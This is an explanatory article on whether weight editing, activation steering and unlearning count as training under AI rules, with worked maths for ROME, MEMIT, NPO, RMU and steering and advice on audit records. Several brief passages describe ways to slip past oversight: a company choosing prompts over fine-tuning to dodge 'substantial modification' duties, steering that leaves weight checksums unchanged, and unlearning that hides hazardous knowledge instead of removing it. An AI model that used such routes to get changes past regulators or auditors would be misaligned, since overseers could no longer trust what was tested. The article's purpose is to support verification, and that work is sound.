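# Do model editing, activation steering and unlearning count as training? Classification and verification for AI safety governance

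## Why it matters whether an intervention counts as training

Developers can change what a trained AI model does without further ordinary training. They can edit its stored numbers directly (model editing), shift its internal signals while it runs (activation steering), or try to remove particular knowledge or skills (unlearning). Many duties in AI safety laws and company policies depend on how much computation training took, who carried it out, and which model it produced. Whether these other changes count as training therefore partly determines a developer's obligations to regulators and the public. The classification does not determine whether the changed model is still as safe as tests on the original suggested.

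Suppose a company releases a language model with a safety report describing which dangerous abilities the company tested for and what it found. Users complain that the model gets stuck repeating itself on long maths problems. An engineer writes a short script that changes some of the model's weights and runs it for ten minutes on one machine, and the repetition mostly stops. The company wants to ship the new version that afternoon, so someone has to decide whether the safety report still applies.

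The example is invented, but the technique is real. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, when prompted to improve the maths of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, wrote a short program that changed parts of Qwen's weights without a training run, and Qwen's maths improved significantly. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026), a post written with three co-authors at UC San Diego, retraces the steps. Astra read through Qwen's answers and confirmed that looping was a critical problem. It generated short pairs of texts with and without repetition, used them to find a direction in Qwen's internal numbers that isolates looping, and used that direction to alter the weight matrices at chosen places. The name of the technique is disputed. Many commentators took it for a new kind of weight editing, while ZhiW argues that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering.

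### What training does to a model

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through layers of multiplication and addition to produce a probability for every possible next piece of text. The parameters, or weights, are the stored numbers that determine these outputs, and they stay the same from one question to the next. The activations are temporary numbers that the model computes while processing a particular input, so they vary with the input.

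*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) describes training as learning patterns from data by repeatedly adjusting a model's parameters to minimise a loss function, which expresses how wrong the model's outputs are as a single number. The usual method is gradient descent. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training software computes the loss by comparing the prediction with the actual next word. The software then works backwards through the layers to calculate, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more text.

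Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe it as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities. The rules measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. Even small models require a very large number of them. One of the Commission's examples, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, took about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

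Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on additional data. The data may be example answers to imitate, human judgements that serve as rewards, the outputs of a stronger model, or simply more text. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources because the developer freezes the original weights and trains only small extra matrices inserted into selected layers. For example, a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers. LoRA can instead train two thin matrices, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, which hold 64,000 numbers in total and multiply together to give a correction to the full matrix. LoRA is training on any ordinary definition, since it runs gradient descent on data, although the original weights stay unchanged unless the developer later merges the correction into them.

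Even "fine-tuning" isn't clearly defined. *Red Teaming AI Policy*, a 2025 paper on how companies might sidestep the EU's AI Act, describes it as training the last layer of a network, which would exclude most of what engineers call fine-tuning. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the Act has no technical definition separating fine-tuning from other modifications.

### The three interventions

In a weight edit, a developer (or, in Astra's case, another model) calculates new values for chosen parameters and overwrites the old ones to alter a specific fact or behaviour. This produces a different weights file, so the model behaves differently for everyone who runs that file.

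Activation steering changes a model's activations while the model runs, but not its stored parameters. Typically, the operator adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at one or more layers each time the model processes text. The operator can restore the original model by removing the vector.

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge or a capability from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The developer chooses a forget set, which is the data whose influence should be removed, and usually a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. Many methods then train the model further on these data, so unlearning is often a form of fine-tuning.

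Researchers classify these techniques differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, place model editing in the post-training stage, alongside alignment and fine-tuning, and note that editing and unlearning methods overlap considerably. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, count unlearning as an alteration of the model. They put steering, along with better prompts and tool use, among "system-level techniques", which do not directly modify the underlying model. Afdideh and colleagues include all of these, even prompting, among 48 post-training techniques, but warn that being listed does not make a technique a retraining event or a substantial modification in law. The same caution applies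 to the other two schemes.

### What depends on the answer

The most direct consequence concerns compute thresholds. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties of evaluation, incident reporting and security. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets its threshold for "frontier models" at 10²⁶ FLOP. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) finds that fine-tuning probably counts toward the total under the AI Act, whose recital 111 mentions it by name, while US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, left the matter unclear. SB 53 includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" by the developer. The looping fix would add very little even if it counted.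 One H100 chip, at the peak speed the Commission uses in its examples, performs about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations in ten minutes, less than a ten-millionth of the AI Act's threshold.

Second, the classification affects whether the result counts as a new or substantially modified model with obligations of its own. The law has to draw this line even though, as Pacchiardi and colleagues concede, there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, because anyone with access can alter software by small degrees. The AI Act defines "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems, meaning whole products with an intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues find that this definition does not carry over directly to general-purpose models, which have no such purpose. SB 53 uses a similar term, "substantially modified version", but applies it to models.

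The classification can also affect who is responsible for the result. Under the AI Act, the provider is the party that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. A downstream modifier is another party that changes it afterwards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) shows why responsibility is hard to assign between them. A modifier can raise the risk by improving the model's capabilities or weakening its safeguards, sometimes without intending to, and may know too little about the underlying model to notice. The original developer knows the model but cannot foresee every change others will make. The classification can also influence which method a company chooses. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a company that adapts a high-risk system through prompts instead of fine-tuning so that it can argue no substantial modification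 took place, even where the effect is the same.

Disclosure duties have their own triggers. In the EU, providers must keep a model's technical documentation up to date throughout its life, though some open-source models are exempt. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces such duties with fines from 2 August 2026. In California, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

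The last consequence is practical and concerns whether old test results still apply after an intervention. Those results describe the model as it was when tested, so no definition of training can decide whether they still hold. A description of the change does not reliably predict its effects either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Testing the vector at one strength would have revealed little about its effects at the others. A change can also shift a model's propensities (what it tends to do) without changing its capabilities (what it can do), and a safety report usually relies on both.

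These questions can have different answers for the same edit. If the company that built the looping model makes the edit itself, the European Commission treats the work as part of the same model's lifecycle, so there is no new model and the company remains responsible. The documentation still needs updating, and the old safety results may no longer hold. If a customer makes the same edit to a downloaded copy, the customer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative threshold is more than a third of the original training compute, and ten minutes on one machine is far below that. By that measure, the customer takes on none of a provider's duties, even though the edited weights are identical and the old safety results are just as uncertain.

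Activation steering changes no stored parameters, so it is hard to call it training, but users still encounter the altered behaviour. Unlearning by gradient descent is clearly training, though it may use little compute. It aims to remove abilities that the model was earlier found to have, which would make that finding out of date.

### Three tests a rule can use

A rule can distinguish important changes to a model from trivial ones by how the developer made the change, how much computation it took, or how much the model's behaviour changed.

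A test of method classifies a change by how it is made, whether by gradient descent on data, a direct calculation on the weights, or a vector added at run time. The developer can apply this test from engineering records on the day of the change, before anyone has run an evaluation. It also shows what evidence should exist. A fine-tuning run has a dataset, and a steering intervention has a vector, a location and a strength.

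A compute test reduces the change to one number, which developers can often estimate in advance. The European Commission chose training compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a figure that providers can calculate fairly easily, though it acknowledges that the figure is an imperfect proxy for capability. The test is meant to identify modifications large enough to be expected to make a significant difference, and to leave out the many businesses that make small adaptations.

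A behavioural test compares a model before and after an intervention. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two versions, one comparing capability profiles, which rate a model across broad areas of ability, and the other comparing answers question by question. Both are meant to observe directly the changes in behaviour that other measures try to predict, but they require more testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat compute, cost and quantity of data as proxies whose value depends on experiments linking them to changes in behaviour.

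The looping fix is a direct calculation on the weights and takes negligible compute. It has changed the model's behaviour on maths, as the engineer intended, but nobody yet knows whether it has changed other behaviour.

Someone who has to approve such a change therefore first needs a record of which parameters or activations changed, by what procedure, with what data and compute, and who made the change. The next step is to use that record to apply legal and company rules, which may set a deadline or require disclosure before release. The developer then measures how the changed model behaves, including on the safety tests the original passed. Finally, someone has to check that the intervention did what its makers claim, which a better score alone cannot establish. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that had gone through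 unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

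## Recording what a weight edit or an unlearning run changes

A weight edit and an unlearning run both produce a new weights file, and the file alone doesn't show which procedure produced it. The developer therefore has to record the procedure while the script, the data and the original weights are still available. The contents of the record depend on the method. Rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes one fact at a time, is simple enough to follow in full, and several later methods build on its mathematics.

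### How ROME changes one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a language model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements under three conditions: normally, with random noise added to the subject's name, and with the same noise but one internal state restored to its clean value. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the last token (word or word fragment) of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each token separately, and little from the attention parts, which move information between tokens.

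A feed-forward part has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the layer's input into a longer vector. The second, W, turns that vector into an output, which the model adds to its running state. ROME treats W as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector that enters W, and it represents the subject of a fact. The value is the output Wk, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. To change a fact, the developer alters W so that the same key produces a different value.

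The software finds the key in a few runs of the model. It feeds in short random texts that end with the subject's name, records the vector that enters W at the last token of the name, and averages these vectors.

The software uses gradient descent to search for the target value v, a vector that would make the model give the new answer if it replaced the layer's output at that token. The loss has two terms. The first is the negative log-probability of the new answer, averaged over the random texts. The second penalizes differences between the model's predictions for "[subject] is a" and those of the unedited model, so that an edit placing the Space Needle in Paris doesn't stop the model from describing it as a tower. The search runs for at most 20 steps and changes no weights.

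With k and v in hand, a formula gives the new matrix directly:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The difference v − Wk is the gap between the value the developer wants and the one the layer gives now. C summarises the keys that the layer usually receives. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. Multiplying W′ by k cancels the denominator and gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. Many other matrices also send k to v. The formula gives the one that least changes the outputs for the sampled keys, measured by squared error. The edit took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

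Developers sometimes call such edits "training-free", which is only partly true. The last step uses no gradients, but the search for v uses example text, a loss function and gradient descent, as training does, though it adjusts one temporary vector instead of the weights. MEND, another editing method that Meng and colleagues compared with ROME, uses a second network to predict the weight change. Training that network takes hours or days, after which each edit takes about a tenth of a second. A record of the edit would be incomplete if it left out that training run.

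### A worked example with four numbers

Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The old output for k is (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1. The edit adds the gap to the first column of W:

W = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] becomes W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), because it has no overlap with k. But the edit also unintentionally changes the output for (0.6, 0.8) from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). This input overlaps with k by 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the full change. In a real model, the keys of different subjects often overlap, so developers also have to test an edit on subjects it should not affect.

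The matrix C is meant to limit such leaks. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) is a very common key, so that C is [[2.44, 1.92], [1.92, 3.56]] instead of the identity. The same edit then moves the output for (0.6, 0.8) by only 0.17 of the full change, but it also moves the output for (0, 1), which the first version left unchanged, by 0.54 of the full change in the opposite direction. The formula protects inputs that are common in the sample by letting the outputs for rarer ones change more. Two developers who insert the same fact but estimate C from different texts will therefore get different weights and different side effects. A change log containing only "moved the Space Needle to Paris" would not distinguish the two edits.

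The added term is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column multiplied by one row. In the 4,000 by 4,000 matrix of the earlier LoRA example, it can change every number, but the column and row describe it completely with 8,000 numbers in total. A developer can easily store these two vectors with the record and subtract their product to restore the original matrix, up to rounding. The LoRA correction in that example is the sum of eight such products, while ROME adds one.

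### Editing thousands of facts at once

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends the method to thousands of facts. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, MEMIT edits the feed-forward matrices of layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to find the vector that would produce the new answer if it were present at layer 8. It then changes W in layer 3 to supply a sixth of the missing difference for every fact, and runs the model again because the edit has altered the activations in later layers. Next it changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest.

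Within one layer, the update again has a closed form, meaning that a formula gives the answer without trial and error:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts side by side, and R holds the differences between their target and current values. C₀ corresponds to C in ROME, multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the edit preserves old associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT solve two versions of the same problem. ROME requires the new key to give exactly v, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts together. MEMIT can therefore miss a target value, so a record of what the developer requested may differ slightly from what the layer now returns.

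In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J took about nine hours. Each fact required up to 25 gradient steps, so the full run could involve as many as 250,000 steps, each on a single vector.

Repeated batches cause a further problem, because each one disturbs the associations that earlier training and earlier edits left behind. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, deal with this by projecting the change onto the null space of the keys they want to preserve. The null space is the set of directions in which those keys have no component, so a change confined to it leaves their outputs as they were. In the 2×2 example, protecting (0.6, 0.8) would confine the edit to the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), and (0.6, 0.8) would give exactly its old output. The formula is close to MEMIT's:

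Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

P is the projection. I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small. Kₚ holds the keys of facts that earlier edits inserted, so that a new edit doesn't undo them.

Fang and colleagues prove that the outputs for the preserved knowledge stay the same. In practice that knowledge is a sample of about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, and the projection treats directions in which the sampled keys are small as if they were zero, since few are exactly zero. The protection is therefore approximate for the sampled facts, and the proof doesn't cover anything outside the sample, such as the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Because of the Kₚ term, the same request also produces different weights depending on which edits came before it. A developer who edits a model every week therefore needs a record of the edits in order, because a list of the facts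 now in force isn't enough to reproduce the model.

### How unlearning runs work

The usual technical definition of unlearning compares the resulting model with one that nobody has actually trained, which never saw the data to be forgotten (the forget set). In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) start from a model trained on a full dataset and aim to fine-tune it until it behaves like one trained on the retain set alone.

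The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the prediction loss on the forget set. Written as something to minimise, the loss is

L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to text y after prompt x. This loss has no lower limit, since the logarithm of a probability falls without end as the probability approaches zero. The updates therefore keep pushing with about the same force after the model has stopped producing the text. Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon drifts far from its starting point and produces gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

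Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), borrows from a common way of training models on human preferences. That method shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. NPO keeps only the worse one, which is the text to forget:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

Here π_ref is the text's probability under the original model, and the developer chooses β. At the start the two probabilities are equal, and NPO pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. The push weakens as the text becomes less likely. With β = 1, once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the push is about 2% of what gradient ascent would apply. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent, so a record that names the method but omits β leaves out much of what determined the result.

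Developers usually add a second loss term that rewards good predictions on the retain set or penalises any departure from the original model on that set. Without it, nothing in the loss protects the model's other abilities.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations inside the model and ignores its outputs. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry together with a method for making models worse at answering them. The loss has two parts:

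L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average over the tokens t of the forget texts of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over the tokens t of the retain texts of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

M_updated(t) is the vector of activations for token t at one chosen layer of the model being updated, and M_frozen(t) is the same vector in an untouched copy of the original. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, drawn once and then held fixed, and c is a large number. The forget term pulls the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector that is hard for later layers to process. The retain term pulls the activations on harmless text back towards their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The software computes the loss at one layer and updates only that layer and the two before it.

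The forget texts for biology were research papers that the question writers had used, and those for cybersecurity were passages from GitHub. The retain texts came from Wikipedia, because the method worked better when they had little in common with the forget texts. An earlier version, called CUT, used steering vectors to push the activations towards those of a novice. Further experiments showed that the activations' size mattered but not their direction, so a random direction worked just as well. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a later variant that adjusts c to the size of the activations on the forget texts.

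Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU are all fine-tuning by mechanism, since each uses a dataset, a loss and gradient updates. *The WMDP Benchmark* calls RMU a fine-tuning method. The aim of removing knowledge appears only in the loss and the choice of data. Afdideh and colleagues deliberately leave the loss function out of their mechanism categories, reasoning that a gradient update is still a parameter update whatever its objective. They classify the aim of removing knowledge under goal and the forget set under data. They put closed-form knowledge editing in a separate mechanism category for mathematical transformations of parameters.

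### Unlearning without gradients

However, the word "unlearning" doesn't guarantee any of this. *LLM unbranding* (2026) describes a continuum from suppressing outputs while the model runs, through editing parameters directly, to further training. According to *EvoMU* (2026), the best-performing methods use further training, often on small added modules such as LoRA, and parameter editing does worse because it suits a few specific facts better than a broad range of behaviour.

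*GROM* (2026) is the clearest exception. It runs the model once over the forget data and once over the retain data, collects the keys that enter a weight matrix, and solves for a single addition to that matrix. The addition is meant to barely change the outputs for the retain keys and to shift those for the forget keys by a set amount, for example so that words distinctive of the forget set receive lower scores. The method takes no gradient steps, not even to find a target vector, so by a strict test of method this unlearning run is further from training than a ROME edit.

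Some methods are hybrids. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) leaves the original weights fixed, changes an added module by a closed-form solution, and then trains a small correction by gradient descent. The log entry "unlearning applied" would fit all of these methods, so the record needs to list the steps taken.

An unlearning run also needs a precise aim. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. Untraining reverses the effect of particular examples, while unlearning in the narrower sense removes a concept or behaviour that the examples illustrate. Suppose a forget set contains one star and two circles from a larger collection of shapes. After untraining, the model may misclassify the star, because few other stars remain in the data, but it can still recognise circles. Unlearning would remove its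 ability to recognise any star or circle. A request to delete one person's data calls for untraining. RMU's developers wanted to remove knowledge beyond the particular examples, since they deliberately trained on texts that only approximate the hazardous knowledge in their test.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Discarding the model and training a new one from scratch without the forget set achieves untraining by definition. Researchers call this exact unlearning. All the methods in the last two sections are approximate, because they start from weights that the forget data helped to form and are meant to reproduce the behaviour of a retrained model. Zhang and colleagues note that retraining a large language model is often infeasible. Retraining also repeats most of the original computation, so the most reliable way to remove the data's influence is also the one that most obviously counts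 as training and produces a new model.

Even a perfect record of exact unlearning doesn't show that the new model lacks a hazardous capability, because exact unlearning only guarantees that the model was not trained on the removed data. A model retrained without a set of virology papers may still learn the same facts from textbooks and web pages that stayed in the training data.

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an approximate unlearning method could not undo copyright infringement, even if its outputs matched those of a retrained model on every input. In their view, the infringement was complete once the developer copied protected works without permission. Their argument depends on the disputed premise that unauthorised training infringes copyright, which they acknowledge many scholars reject. The point about records holds without that premise. Unlearning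 changes how a model behaves but not what it was trained on, so the forget set stays in the training documentation, next to an entry for the run that tried to remove its influence.

### How the methods compare with ordinary fine-tuning

The table sets the methods beside full fine-tuning and LoRA. "Gradient steps" refers to the steps that produce the change itself.

| Method | Data | Gradient steps | Parameters changed | Persistence |
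|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Often thousands of examples or more | Many, on the weights | All | In the saved weights |
| LoRA | Often tens to hundreds of examples | Many, on small added matrices | None of the originals until merged | Removable until merged |
| ROME | One fact, short random texts, a Wikipedia sample | Up to 20, on one vector | One matrix in one layer | In the saved weights |
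| MEMIT | Up to thousands of facts, a Wikipedia sample | Up to about 25 per fact, on vectors | One matrix in each of several layers | In the saved weights |
| Gradient ascent, NPO | Forget set, usually a retain set | Many, on the weights or on LoRA matrices | All, or only the added ones | As for full fine-tuning or LoRA |
| RMU | Forget and retain texts | Many, on the weights | Three neighbouring layers | In the saved weights |
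| GROM | Forget and retain texts | None | One matrix at a time | In the saved weights |
| Retraining | Everything except the forget set | A full training run | All | A new set of weights |

Persistence hardly distinguishes the methods in the table, because all of them except an unmerged LoRA module leave a change that lasts until someone restores the old file. The number of parameters changed distinguishes them no better. As a comparison for ROME, Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned a single feed-forward matrix in one layer on the new fact, stopping once the loss was low enough. The fine-tuned model and the ROME model each differed from the original in one matrix of the same kind, and both changes were meant to insert the same fact.

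The remaining difference is that fine-tuning reaches the new weights by repeated small steps, while an edit calculates them in one. This matters to an engineer but is a weak basis for classification. The MEMIT formula gives the matrix that minimises a squared error over a set of keys and values, and gradient descent on the same error would slowly reach the same matrix. A rule that counted only repeated adjustment as training would treat two developers with practically identical files differently because one of them had used a formula. A rule that counted any use of gradient descent would include ROME, which never applies the gradients to the weights, and leave out GROM, which aims to remove knowledge from the model altogether.

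### Whether the finished weights reveal the method

A regulator or customer who has both files can subtract the original weights from the new ones, and the pattern of differences narrows down which method was used. A ROME edit makes a rank-one change to only one matrix. MEMIT changes a short run of layers, and the rank of the change in each layer can't exceed the number of facts edited. Merging a LoRA module makes a low-rank change to every matrix the developer chose to adapt. RMU changes three neighbouring layers, and full fine-tuning usually changes nearly all the weights.

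*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) takes this kind of analysis further for ROME. It uses the rank-one form of the update to find the edited layer, and the edited matrix to identify the relation involved, such as which sport a person plays. An undeclared ROME edit may therefore be detectable.

These traces are evidence of where a change sits and how complex it is, but several methods can leave the same traces. A ROME edit, a rank-one LoRA module trained on one matrix and then merged, and a single gradient step on a single input vector all have the same form. NPO run through LoRA matrices looks structurally like any other LoRA fine-tuning, even though NPO was used to remove a capability and the other fine-tuning may add one. Rounding also obscures the traces, because a rank-one change is no longer exactly rank one when the file is stored at low precision. If a developer makes several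 changes before release, the weight difference shows only their sum.

The weight difference reveals even less about the aim and the data. It doesn't include the forget set, the random vector u, the value of β or the number of abandoned attempts, and it can't show how much computation those attempts used.

A better check is to rerun the procedure and compare the result with the released file, which someone else can do if the developer has kept the original weights, script, data, settings and random seeds. For a closed-form edit with the same k, v and C, the two should agree almost to the last digit. A gradient run is harder to reproduce exactly, because small numerical differences between machines build up over many steps. The comparison then has to allow some tolerance, or the developer has to keep intermediate copies of the weights so an auditor can repeat short stretches of the run.

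## Recording what activation steering changes, and when it becomes a weight edit

A weight edit produces a new weights file, which an auditor can compare with the old one. Activation steering leaves the weights file unchanged, so the evidence of the change is in the software that runs the model. But a developer can write a steering vector into the weights, and in the simplest case the edited model produces exactly the same outputs as the steered one.

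### How steering works

Steering software replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets its strength. In many methods h is the model's running state after that layer, which is a separate list of numbers for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 entries, and so does v.

The usual way to find v is to compare the model's activations on contrasting texts. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, give the example of activation addition, a method that runs the model on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" and takes the difference. Other methods average over many texts:

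v = (average h on texts with the trait) − (average h on texts without it)

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used averages of this kind to make reasoning models write shorter solutions. They had each model solve the training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, and picked out the shortest 5% and the longest 5% of its solutions. Subtracting the average activations of the long group from those of the short group gave a vector for brevity. But the shortest solutions probably belong to easier problems, so the vector may also reflect differences between easy and hard problems. A record of only the intended trait would omit this possibility, so records should also include the texts and the rule used to select them.

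A developer can also take v from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. Researchers label these directions, called features, by looking at the texts on which they are active, and the developer picks one, such as a feature for formal language. Picking a feature takes almost no computation, but training the autoencoder requires gradient descent on many activations. The record should include that training run, as with MEND's second network in weight editing.

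The comparison can also be between a model and a fine-tuned copy of it. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a copy, ran both models on the same prompts, and used the average difference between their activations as v. Steering with v can then give the original model some of the copy's behaviour without transferring any of the copy's weights.

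Only the product αv affects the model, so "strength 3" means little unless the record also gives the vector's length. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied α on two models with about 7 and 9 billion parameters, and compared the probabilities of two answers to each question, one showing the target trait and one showing its opposite. The log of the ratio between these probabilities rose roughly linearly with α at low strengths and levelled off at higher ones. The models' ability to give a coherent, relevant answer of either kind was best near α = 0 and fell as steering grew stronger. Scaling a LoRA correction or a fine-tuned weight change instead gave curves of similar shape, so at least on these two models, strength mattered in much the same way for changes to weights as for changes to activations.

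### Where the change is stored and what removes it

The vector is usually stored in its own small file. A few lines of the inference code, which runs the model on users' requests, add it at the chosen layer. To remove it, the operator deletes those lines or sets α to zero. If the server stores intermediate results for common prompts, the operator also has to clear those, because they still include the vector's effect. Steering doesn't change the weights file, so the file's checksum, a short code that engineers compute to detect changes, stays the same throughout.

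A matching checksum therefore doesn't show that users are getting the model the developer tested. An auditor also needs the inference code and the vector file. Where the change is stored also affects who receives it. If a company steers a model on its own servers and also publishes the weights, people who download them get the unsteered model.

### Why a constant vector equals a bias term

In the feed-forward part of a layer, the second weight matrix W turns a vector a into Wa, and the model adds the result to its running state r. Many networks also add a bias b, a stored list of numbers that is the same for every input. The state after the layer is then

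h = r + Wa + b

and steering changes it to

h′ = r + Wa + b + αv = r + Wa + (b + αv)

A developer can therefore replace b with b + αv, save the file and delete the steering code. For every token of every prompt, the model then produces the same activations and outputs as under steering, apart from rounding. Some models, including the Llama family, have no bias in this position, which is equivalent to b = 0, so the developer has to add one to the file. In Llama 3.1 8B, this adds 4,096 numbers to the existing 8 billion. Xu and colleagues state the same equivalence and treat steering as a special case of a parameter update.

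In the earlier 2×2 example, where W was the identity matrix, the ROME edit moved each output in proportion to the input's overlap with the key. Steering with v = (0, 1) and α = 2 instead moves every output by (0, 2), so (1, 0) becomes (1, 2) and (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 2.8). Steering with a constant vector is in effect a rank-one edit whose key matches every input equally.

This is a problem for any rule that depends on whether the weights changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify steering as a system-level technique. Under their classification, a company modifies the model if it saves a brevity vector as a bias, but not if it adds the same vector in its inference code, even though no user could tell the two products apart. The dispute over whether Astra's looping fix was weight editing or steering is hard to settle for a similar reason, because the same change can fit both descriptions.

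A change to a model's bias terms can also be converted into steering vectors. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) mentions BitFit, a fine-tuning method that trains only those terms. A developer could run BitFit, subtract the old biases from the new ones, and ship the differences as steering vectors alongside the original weights file. That file would be unchanged, even though the developer had plainly trained the model.

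### When steering cannot be written as a bias

A bias applies to every token, so steering is equivalent to a bias edit only if it also applies to every token. Suppose a company's software adds the brevity vector only when a user asks a maths question. No fixed bias can do this, because the code controls when the vector is added. The record then has to include the rule for switching the vector on and any classifier the rule relies on.

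Steering can also stop partway through an answer. Cao and colleagues added their vectors throughout the prompt and for an adjustable number of tokens at the start of the answer. A bias would still act on the tokens after that.

Each value of the steering strength α corresponds to a different bias, so the vector that Hewitt trained to steer a model towards four tasks at four strengths would become four different weights files. An operator who lets users adjust α with a slider is offering a range of models, and testing one setting covers only one of them.

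In some methods the added vector depends on the activations. For example, an operator may hold a sparse-autoencoder feature at a fixed level, so the size of the shift depends on how active the feature already was. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes a more general version, which passes h through a small two-layer network and adds the output to h. No bias can reproduce a shift that differs from token to token. But the developer could still save the small network as an extra component of the model, so whether the change belongs to the code or to the model still depends partly on how the developer stores it.

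An auditor can check a claimed conversion with fairly little compute by running the steered model and the edited model on the same prompts and comparing their activations token by token. If the steering was truly converted to a bias, the activations should match up to rounding. The prompts should include some that elicit long answers and some outside the intended use, because steering that applies only part of the time is most likely to differ from the edit in those cases.

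### Steer2Edit, a selective conversion

Sun and colleagues designed Steer2Edit to turn a steering vector into weight edits without copying the steering exactly. They give two reasons for moving the change into the weights. Steering treats all tokens and components alike, which can disturb unrelated behaviour, and software for running models efficiently is usually built for a fixed sequence of calculations with nothing inserted between layers.

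The method considers each attention head and each feed-forward neuron separately. If Wᵢ is the matrix through which component i writes to the running state, the edit is

ΔWᵢ = λᵢ v̂ᵢ k̂ᵢᵀ

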